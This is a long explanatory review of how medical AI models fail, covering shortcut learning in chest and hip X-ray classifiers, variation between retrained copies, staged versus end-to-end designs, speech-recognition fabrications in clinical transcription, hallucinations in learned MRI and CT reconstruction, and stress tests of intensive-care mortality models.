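Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, built the hip-fracture detector that Petersen and colleagues cite. Its only input was the X-ray, but it could pick up a good deal about the patient and the hospital from the pixels. Using the same image features, the researchers could identify the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predict fairly well whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Such data about how the hospital handled the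 case, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

To find out what the image model relied on, researchers retested it on sets in which half the X-rays showed a fracture. They paired each fracture X-ray with a fracture-free one from a similar patient, and made the matching stricter with each new set.

| How they chose the fracture-free X-rays | AUC |
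| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing. A careful tester might have matched only on age and sex, and would have found nothing.

However, the detector was weak to begin with. Its network had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers left its weights unchanged. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, reduced the network's 2,048 output features to ten numbers, and fitted a simple formula to those numbers using only 572 fracture images. This processing may lose a thin fracture line. Because the network's weights stayed fixed, this was not end-to-end training, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from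 hospital data in general than about end-to-end models.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. This might be because the model used a separate network to crop the image to the hip joint before classifying it. But it also had sharper images, about twice as many training examples and more carefully checked labels, and there were fewer recorded variables to match on, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the cropping contributed.

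### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network end-to-end. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients, and the hospital's pneumonia labels included cases where the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

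A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The pooled figure was higher because it includes pairs of a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and a clear film from the NIH, which a model can rank correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film scored 0.861 on the pooled films.

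A network trained to recognise which hospital a film came from was right on more than 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal markers in the corners were a strong clue, but when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Developing a model for a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem, because another network told Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error, and the two departments had different rates of pneumonia.

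Zech and colleagues then tested whether differences in disease rates encourage this shortcut. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
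| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored on the held-out test. In Indiana the balanced network had the highest AUC, but that result is uncertain because Indiana contributed only 39 films with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The rise in the held-out scores is much more certain, and it is enough to show that a better test score can come entirely from a shortcut.

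### COVID-19 and films from before the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on a mixture even more lopsided than the one in the table's top row. They took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections separated sick from healthy perfectly. According to *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022), developers produced hundreds of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays, and most failed external tests.

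DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach with two training collections. One combined 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other took both kinds from the same region of Spain, which they expected to leave less room for shortcuts. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. All the networks, including those trained on the Spanish collection, did worse on X-rays from the collection they had not been trained on. Average AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out X-rays from the training collection to 0.70 on the other collection in one case, and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other.

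They then looked for the features responsible, partly by altering images. In one test, they swapped the "L" or "R" markers between a COVID-negative film and a COVID-positive one. The network's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about 50%, though the lungs had not changed. The estimate for the positive film dropped only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the network was also using other features of that film, which may or may not have been medical.

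Other groups saw similar failures in published models. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) ran COVID-Net on two collections of X-rays taken before the disease existed, and the model classified 55.3% of one and 23.4% of the other as COVID-19. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), three models with AUCs above 0.93 on public data did much worse on other data, including X-rays from a British hospital trust.

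DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the networks' complexity caused the gap between the two kinds of test. The gap was no smaller with a simpler network or with a logistic regression on fixed image features. It also persisted when they counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. So the gap seems to come mostly from how researchers assembled the data.

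Even good external results would not have ruled out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, on films from a new source. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, which is easy to see on a film. A network that had learned to look for the tube could score well on stored films at every hospital that tested it, but miss a pneumothorax in an emergency patient who had not yet been treated.

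### Failures in the data and failures left to chance

D'Amour and colleagues separate structural failures from failures due to underspecification. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, so any learner that works properly will use it. Surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles are an example, because they reflect a judgement that may rest on information missing from the photograph. Zech and colleagues' hospital shortcut is another, because knowing the hospital raised the pooled score. In a failure due to underspecification, a model that ignores the shortcut would score just as well, and whether training finds that model depends on chance. The time stamps in the kidney records are the clearest medical case.

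Retraining a model several times helps to show whether a failure comes from the data or the training procedure. If ten copies all fail badly at a new hospital, the data are the likely cause. If only some fail, the data were sufficient to produce a good model, but the training procedure could not reliably select one. Many real failures probably have both causes. DeGrave and colleagues trained several copies on each collection, and the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.003 and 0.006 on held-out films but 0.05 and 0.04 on external ones. The average AUC dropped substantially on external films for every collection, which suggests a problem with the data, but some copies also did noticeably worse than others. Part of that extra variation may have arisen because the split of films into training and test sets also changed between copies.

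### Do larger models behave more predictably?

Developers now usually start from a large network already trained on an enormous dataset. D'Amour and colleagues used everyday photographs to test whether this pretraining makes a model's behavior depend less on chance. They trained 50 copies of a standard network and 30 copies of a much larger one pretrained on about 300 million images, then tested all of them on clean and altered photographs.

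| Test photographs | Standard network: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Larger pretrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

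The larger network was far more accurate on difficult photographs. Its copies differed less than the standard network's on photographs with pixelation or altered brightness, but as much or more on the rest. All 30 of its copies shared one pretraining run, so these figures don't include any chance variation from pretraining.

That variation can be large in language models. The researchers pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and then trained each version 20 times on specific tasks. In one task, judging how similar two sentences are, test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Yet the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In another task, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. Medical products that different companies build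 on the same pretrained model may therefore share behaviors that arose by chance during pretraining.

BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and the recent medical evidence is mixed. *Nanopath* (2026) trained models for microscope slides with three random seeds for each of two recipes. The overall scores varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.0004 around means of 0.619 and 0.646. This is reassuring for comparing recipes by overall score but less so for a particular hospital, because results can improve on one kind of slide and worsen on another without changing the overall score. *Nanopath* also tested ten networks with random, untrained weights, which averaged 0.473 and did better than chance on some tasks. One possible explanation is shortcuts that identify the group of patients, but the experiment could not separate this from other explanations.

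*MVC-Bench* (2026) trained each of its medical models, which combine images with text, three times and measured how much their calibration changed. Whether the results were stable depended on the pretrained network used, and versions of one called MedCLIP varied especially widely on some measures.

Newer networks still perform worse at unfamiliar hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several designs on four large public collections and tested each on the others. All did well on their own collection and worse elsewhere. When models trained on the Spanish collection PadChest were tested on either of two American ones, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5 for every design. That measure also depends on how common each disease is, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how many more mistakes the models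 made.

Scale and pretraining clearly raise average performance on unfamiliar images, but there is little evidence so far that they make it easier to predict how one trained copy will behave. A more direct test would repeat the eye experiment on a current medical model, pretraining each copy separately, and compare the copies on images from a scanner not used in training. Pretraining a large model ten times is expensive, so it may make sense to start with smaller ones.

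### Remedies tried in training

Better data is the obvious remedy for a structural failure. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, equalizing disease rates at the two hospitals removed the gap between the held-out and Indiana results but lowered the held-out score. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek said that changing the data had a sizable effect on their models, while changing the network's design had little.

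Some corrections made after the images are collected can't fix a badly assembled dataset. One popular method trains a network to ignore anything that reveals where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this fails if all the positive films come from one source and all the negative films from another, because a network that can't tell the sources apart then can't tell sick patients from healthy ones.

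Cropping the image to the lungs removes corner markers and text. But Zech and colleagues found clues to which hospital an image came from in most regions of the image, so cropping is unlikely to remove them all. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. Differences between the data sources still affected the results.

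Radiologists can also mark where each abnormality is, so that the network learns the location as well as the name of the disease. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared this with ordinary whole-image labels. With a fifth of the training data, the location marks raised the held-out AUC for pneumothorax from 0.92 to 0.95 and for calcium deposits in the aorta from 0.85 to 0.94, but lowered it for fractures from 0.91 to 0.86. The paper found no evidence of a difference on an external collection for pneumothorax, tuberculosis or fluid around the lungs. The extra work seems worthwhile only for some diseases.

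For underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues propose adding a requirement that separates the good copies from the bad, such as stable predictions when the time stamps change. This need not reduce accuracy, since by definition the good copies score as well as the others, but somebody has to think of the right requirement. In their experiments, a copy that did well on one demanding test often did no better than average on another, so choosing the copy that performs best with a new camera may not improve accuracy for patients with darker skin. Averaging the predictions of all the copies is a common alternative, but the average includes the bad ones and can do worse than a well-chosen single copy.

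### From a changed score to an injured patient

None of the copies in these experiments guided a patient's treatment. In the kidney study, a changed decision means that a risk estimate crossed a threshold after researchers altered a stored record. For a patient to come to harm, a similar change would have to occur in real records, staff would have to overlook the worsening blood results, and earlier treatment would have to have made a difference. The experiments measured none of these steps. Zech and colleagues deliberately made their most lopsided training sets extreme, so the results from those sets are weak evidence of how often commercial products have learned such a shortcut.

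The variation between retrained copies indicates that the held-out score does not fully determine how a model will behave. But a manufacturer sells only one copy, and the buyer needs to know how that copy behaves on local patients, which only a test of the installed copy can establish.

The experiments may also understate the problem, because D'Amour and colleagues mostly changed only the random numbers. Development teams make many other choices for convenience, such as how many images the software processes at a time or how quickly it adjusts the weights, and each could lead to a different model with the same score. The researchers expect varying these as well to reveal a much wider range of behaviour.

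## Comparisons of end-to-end and staged designs

The retraining experiments don't show how much end-to-end training itself contributes to these failures. Underspecification also affected linear formulas, and a hip-fracture detector relied on a shortcut even though its image network had fixed weights. A more direct test would be to build a staged and an end-to-end system from the same patients' data and run both at a new hospital. One study of eye scans carried out about half of this test.

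### A tissue map between two networks

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system for optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The system recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. The first network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, fluid or an imaging artefact. The second network receives only the resulting tissue map and produces the referral recommendation and a list of likely diagnoses. The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans, with tissues outlined by hand on about three slices of each, and the second on the maps of 14,884 scans for which they knew the right referral.

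On 997 new patients, the staged system got 5.5% of referrals wrong. The two best of eight human experts, using the same scans, got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. De Fauw and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network to go straight from the raw scan to the referral, and it got 5.5% wrong too, so the readable intermediate step did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The staged system got 46.6% of referrals wrong for 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine. Adding 152 hand-outlined scans from the new machine to the first network's training data and retraining only that network cut errors to 4 of 116, or 3.4%. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but chance cannot explain a drop that large. In a small trial with a third type of scanner, six outlined scans were enough to cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

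The staged design didn't prevent the failure, but it made the fault easier to find and repair. Both of its networks were trained on scans from one type of scanner, and the first failed on scans from an unfamiliar type, much as an end-to-end model might have. On those scans, the first network's map showed retinal layers that no eye has, which a clinician can spot without waiting for a diagnosis. The researchers also ran five copies of that network, and the copies' maps differed strongly, which could serve as an automatic warning. The repair required outlines of tissue but no new patients with confirmed outcomes, which an end-to-end network would probably have needed. The main results for the second scanner cover only the staged system, so they don't show which design would have made more errors there.

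When one network maps an eye scan and a second uses the map to recommend a referral, a tester can check the map itself. A specialist can outline the fluid on a few hundred slices and measure how far the first network's outlines differ. If a referral is wrong, the tester can give the second network a hand-drawn map of the same eye. If the referral is then right, the fault was in the first network.

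The map also limits the system. It allows one label per point, so any sign of disease without its own label never reaches the second network. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work directly where the map lacks information needed for a diagnosis. They suggest more detailed labels, which might help with glaucoma, for example. Even a correct map doesn't guarantee a decision that experts would agree on, since the study's eight experts were unanimous on only 63.5% of cases when they had the full clinical notes.

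### Heart traces and errors that add up

The main argument for end-to-end training is accuracy, and its best-known medical example is the 2020 PhysioNet heart-trace competition. All of the top ten teams trained end to end, but so did most of the others, so this could be due to chance. The evidence from hand-designed features, such as the durations of the heart's waves, seems stronger. None of the fifteen teams that used them reached the top ten, which would happen by luck alone about 0.5% of the time. However, Hong and colleagues point out that seven of the fifteen also did not use deep learning, so the features may not explain their lower rankings.

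The competition was a fairly demanding test because 10,000 of the 16,630 test recordings came from an undisclosed source that had contributed nothing to the training set. The winners had to do more than recognise familiar hospitals, so their success should not be dismissed as a product of shortcuts.

Their advantage may come from avoiding accumulated errors. If a system has three stages, each is right 95% of the time, and no later stage can correct an earlier mistake, the whole system is right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). In the eye system, however, the second network was trained on the first network's maps, so it could learn to allow for their usual faults. That may be why the staged design did as well as the end-to-end one on the familiar scanner. Hong and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the task, which seems right because these comparisons are largely inconclusive.

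### Models that must name their findings

Tissue maps suit diseases that change the shape of an organ. For other diseases, developers can use a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named clinical findings and then makes the diagnosis from them. For a mole, the findings might be an irregular border, several colours and recent growth. A doctor who disagrees with one finding can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

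A staged model that bases its diagnosis only on a fixed list of findings can be less accurate if the list is incomplete. Suppose 100 patients have the same answer for every finding on the list, and 70 of them have the disease. The model must give all 100 the same diagnosis, so it will be wrong about at least 30, even if the image contains a sign that would separate them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as fundamentally limited by the choice of concepts.

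A staged model that scores clinical findings and then makes a diagnosis from those scores can also use information that the findings don't describe. The scores are usually decimals, which can carry more information than a yes or no. For example, the score for "irregular border" might be about 0.81 in melanomas and 0.84 in harmless moles. A doctor would read both as yes, but the diagnostic stage can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. It can keep the model accurate even when the findings no longer explain the diagnosis.

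*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage, in which a model relies on information other than its concepts. The first test gives each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and retrains the model. These labels are useless, so accuracy on new images should drop to the level of guessing. The second test replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something other than the concepts. In a hospital, a doctor who corrected one of such a model's predicted concepts could make the diagnosis worse. One popular design leaked strongly in these tests, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. The images were everyday photographs in ten or a hundred categories, so the size of the problem in medical models remains unclear.

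Good accuracy is not evidence that a model uses its concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows mathematically that if a linear rule can separate the classes using the d numbers that describe each image, a set of random "concepts" whose size is proportional to d will usually preserve that separation. A developer could give those random quantities medical names and the model would still be accurate.

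Leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information each predicted concept carried about the answer than the concept's true value did. The standard design scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a buyer who relied on this score alone would choose the model whose concepts have the least to do with its answer.

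Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 descriptions of a patient, which greatly limits how much hidden information can pass through but also discards differences in severity. The eye system's map is similarly restricted to one tissue label per point. Its first network was also trained without diagnoses, so training did not reward encoding them in the map. However, a map has many thousands of points and could still carry information about the scanner.

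### Words that nobody spoke

Errors are harder to define when the output is text. Speech recognisers once combined separate models of sounds and language, but most advanced ones are now single end-to-end models. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is one of the most widely used.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the human transcript. They found that Whisper had invented phrases or whole sentences for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one recording, a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, and Whisper added instructions for mixing softened butter in a bowl.

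About 38% of the transcripts with fabrications contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as invented violence, relationships or illnesses. The count of fabrications is probably too low, because the method missed any that came out the same both times. As a rough illustration, if each of the 90 ten-second segments in a 15-minute consultation had a 1% chance of containing a fabrication, about 60% of consultations would have at least one.

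Fabrication was more common for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% of recordings compared with 1.2% for the others (p = 0.019). Pauses probably explain only part of this gap. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the rest. In the researchers' statistical model, that difference would multiply the odds of a fabrication by about 1.3.

Whisper probably invents phrases because of how it generates transcripts. It chooses each piece of text using both the audio and the text it has already produced, and its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings also taught it which words usually follow which. Clear speech mostly determines the next word. During a pause, the audio provides little information, so the model relies on what usually comes next, and one invented phrase makes another more likely. Whisper also adds "thanks for watching", which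 suggests that it learned partly from video subtitles. Koenecke and colleagues offer the reliance on language patterns as a hypothesis, and they could not inspect the training data.

"Careless Whisper" tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on 187 recordings selected because OpenAI's Whisper had fabricated text when transcribing them. It found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion goes too far because of how the recordings were selected. A rival that fabricated text just as often as Whisper, but on unrelated recordings, would still have about a 7% chance of fabricating nothing on these 187. It's very unlikely that all five had Whisper's failure rate and fabricated nothing by chance, so Whisper probably was worse than most of them. Whisper had also improved by December 2023, when it fabricated text on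 only 12 of the 187.

### Current speech models

Later tests found fabrication in other companies' models too. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people label the output of seven leading models, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven fabricated text, in 21% to 44% of clips. The researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates don't show how often the models fabricate text in everyday use. Most fabrications were short phrases such as "thank you", but a language model graded more than a quarter of each model's fabrications as seriously changing the meaning.

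Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred spoken. Barański and colleagues found fabrications in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, so a transcript with a good score can still contain them. The best automatic detector they tried caught 58.5% of the clips for which one version of Whisper fabricated text, and almost half of its alarms were false.

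Comparing designs gives a better idea of why speech recognition models add words that nobody spoke. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that convert audio to text with no readable intermediate step. On 511 clips of Indian-accented English, the largest Whisper model added 9.6 unspoken words per hundred, while a medium-sized one added 1.5. Five newer models that use a pretrained large language model to write the text all stayed below 3.1. When the researchers inserted silence into clips, errors barely rose for some of the newer models but climbed steadily for Whisper and for the two newer models that compress the audio most.

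All nine models are end-to-end, so end-to-end training alone can't explain such large differences between them, and neither can a strong language model. The researchers suggest that the differences depend on how much of the audio's detail reaches the part of the model that generates text. The one model without a language model got about 32% of words wrong on mobile phone recordings, compared with 8% for the largest Whisper model and 5% for the best newer model. Giving up knowledge of language to prevent fabrication would therefore make transcripts much less accurate.

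The newer models still fail on poor audio. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found few fabrications by Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B on clear speech, but rates of up to 20% on noisy telephone calls. Older versions also remain in use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that invented text is worse than an error message because the software that receives the transcript cannot recognise it as invented.

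Developers can put a separate speech detector in front of the recogniser to cut out silent stretches. This brings back a small staged element, which a tester can check on silent recordings. The detector can't prevent fabrications while somebody is speaking, such as those in the earnings calls.

### Nabla's reply

The findings mattered to hospitals because some were already using Whisper-based tools, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. The tool erased the original audio, which Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, said was for data safety. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

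In its reply, Nabla (2024) said it had retrained Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress fabrications. Its software also splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and information about the patient. Clinicians then review the note while they still remember the visit. Nabla does not store recordings by default because it said this would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, but clinicians can keep the audio if the patient consents.

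Nabla also ran its model on the 187 recordings. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau report that human reviewers found no fabrications in three passes. This is useful evidence that retraining can remove known failures, but it is the company's own test, and Whisper had already stopped fabricating text on 175 of those recordings by December 2023. The recordings are also interviews about Cinderella, which are a poor substitute for medical consultations, so a new sample of noisy clinic recordings would have been more convincing.

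Checking each fact in the note against the transcript can catch a fact that the note-writing model added. It is much less likely to catch a drug that the speech recogniser invented, because the drug appears in both the transcript and the note. Only the recording or someone's memory of the visit can reveal that error. Nabla's product is staged and produces a transcript that a person can read, but a tester can't verify the transcript once the audio is gone.

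### How a reconstructed scan gains or loses a feature

An MRI machine measures how strongly different patterns of waves are present in the body, and software turns those measurements into an image. A complete set takes a long time to collect, so hospitals often collect only a fraction of it and the software fills in the rest.

A shortened scan can produce the same measurements for two different bodies. In a simplified example, two neighbouring points have brightness values of 5 and 5 in healthy tissue, and 8 and 2 if there is a small cyst. If the scan measures only their sum, it records 10 in both cases, so the software must use something other than the measurements to choose between them. A conventional method applies a rule written by people, such as a preference for smooth images, and returns 5 and 5. A trained network returns whichever values were most common in similar training images.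 It can therefore erase a real cyst, or add one to a healthy patient's image if cysts were common in the training data.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) demonstrates this with real brain scans. The researchers pasted details, including a cyst and a mass, from one image into another in a way that hardly changed the measurements. A trained network then produced images much like the originals, without the added details. Some of the altered images may not be anatomically realistic. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows two errors from earlier work, an extra fold added to a brain image and a cartilage tear missing from a knee image. According to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, the risk grows as scans get faster and collect fewer measurements.

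### Learned and conventional reconstruction

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would most change the reconstructed image, and found several that were almost invisible but produced serious artefacts. They also added small card symbols and letters to images to see whether the networks would preserve them. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost them all, while another kept them clearly despite never having seen such symbols. Of the five networks that could accept extra measurements, three produced worse images when given more.

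Conventional methods performed well under the same disturbances, and Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable. But they had designed the tiny changes to harm the networks. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) used ten knee scans to search separately for the changes that would most harm each method. The conventional method then performed badly too. Trained and conventional methods also lost similar amounts of accuracy on scans from another source, and the conventional method was worse at recovering small details. These results seriously weaken the case that learning causes the instability.

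A study by FDA staff supports the same conclusion. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared small patches of reconstructed images with the same patches from complete scans, and flagged those that differed too much in medium-sized detail. They used 196 patches from four brain scans.

| Share of measurements used | Reconstruction method | Patches flagged |
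| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all | Direct calculation | 2 (1.0%) |
| Half | Direct calculation | 22 (11.2%) |
| A third | Direct calculation | 60 (30.6%) |
| A third | Trained network | 43 (21.9%) |
| A third | Conventional method with a hand-written rule | 42 (21.4%) |

The network and the conventional method did about equally badly, even though the network was trained on scans of adults and tested on scans of children. Missing measurements seem to matter more here than the choice of method. However, the sample is very small, and the flagged problems include blur and stripes as well as false anatomy.

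Designs with equal error counts may also differ in how dangerous their errors are. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that hand-written rules can cause visible losses, such as excessive smoothing, which may alert a radiologist to be careful. A trained network can produce a sharp, plausible image that is wrong. In CT images that a network had sharpened, Kc and colleagues found two loops of bowel where the patient had one, an error nobody could have recognised without the original. A second network scored higher on standard measures of image quality but had more flagged patches (901 compared with 787, out of about 12,000).

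Some newer systems alternate between a learned step and a step that forces the image to agree with the measurements. The second step can't determine which image is correct when several agree equally well. For example, if the scan measures only the sum of two values, 5 and 5 fits as well as 8 and 2. Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that learned reconstruction often reduces noise and helps readers, but may hide subtle findings or create false ones at very low radiation doses or strong settings. Qurashi recommends that hospitals have a procedure for returning to conventional reconstruction when necessary. Conventional reconstruction can expose some errors if the hospital has kept the raw measurements, but if the scan never measured the detail in question, the patient needs another scan.

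## Tests with constructed cases

Hospital archives hold few examples of the patients for whom a wrong answer would matter most. In one standard dataset from MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of intensive-care records, 13.2% of patients died. A held-out test on 15% of those records would include only about 420 deaths from all causes combined. Testers can fill the gaps by constructing cases. They can change one vital sign in a real record, simulate a patient deteriorating hour by hour, or remove the image from a question and see whether the answer changes. Each of these stress tests checks one required behaviour, but someone has to decide the right answer for each constructed case.

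### One abnormal vital sign

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using 17 measurements taken over 48 hours. They used 21,139 stays from the MIMIC-III dataset and, separately, 30,681 from the eICU dataset.

The researchers built each case from the record of a real patient who had survived with healthy values throughout. They replaced one measurement, such as the breathing rate, with values close to a chosen level for all 48 hours, and repeated this for every level in the range the data covered. In other cases they changed two or six vital signs together. Nearly all the 177,507 test cases came from the records of five patients.

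In the paper's headline result, the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the constructed cases, but the results varied widely. The table covers three of the models trained on MIMIC-III. The LSTM is a network that processes the record hour by hour, and the channel-wise version first processes each measurement separately. Logistic regression is a much simpler formula, here applied to 714 summary numbers, such as the lowest blood pressure in the first 12 hours.

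| Dangerous cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise network estimated an average risk of death of 5% for dangerously fast breathing, far below its alarm threshold of 22%. A transformer, a newer type of network, reacted more strongly to several vital signs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

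Pias and colleagues labelled a case as a death if its values stayed in a dangerous range. This label is questionable when only one value is abnormal. Doctors treat very high blood sugar and many patients survive it, so a prediction of survival from a model trained on hospital records may be correct. The model would still be a poor alarm, because staff need to know about the blood sugar whether or not the patient will die. The tests are better evidence that these models make poor alarms than that their predictions of death are wrong.

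Some of the comparisons don't need a label, because the risk of death shouldn't rise when the injury is milder. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores eye-opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, with higher scores for milder injuries. The channel-wise network predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with full marks for eyes and speech but no movement, and 58% for the same patient with a movement score of 3. Logistic regression did better, predicting a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury. But the researchers tested every combination of scores, including some that are barely possible. One of the LSTM's failures involved a patient who spoke normally but didn't open their eyes or move, even in response to pain.

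### Letting a patient deteriorate

Pias and colleagues also used the LSTM itself to generate cases. They kept the model's weights fixed and altered the record of a patient who had survived, for whom the correct prediction is a low risk of death. They calculated how a small change in each hourly measurement would affect the model's error, shifted the measurements slightly in the direction that increased it, and repeated the process. For a survivor, a larger error means a higher predicted risk of death, so the record gradually came to look like that of a sicker patient.

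This produced 12 cases. A single vital sign worsened in nine of them, and several worsened in the other three. Two doctors reviewed all 12 and confirmed that each should be rated high risk. They also reviewed six of the others, so doctors checked 18 of the 177,507 constructed cases. The remaining labels came from published normal ranges.

The LSTM's score of 8 out of 12 is weak evidence of its performance, because the method pushes each case towards the point where the LSTM starts to predict death. The LSTM predicted an average risk of 22% or 23% for the cases it caught, right at the threshold. The test is fairer for the other two models, which were not used to make the cases.

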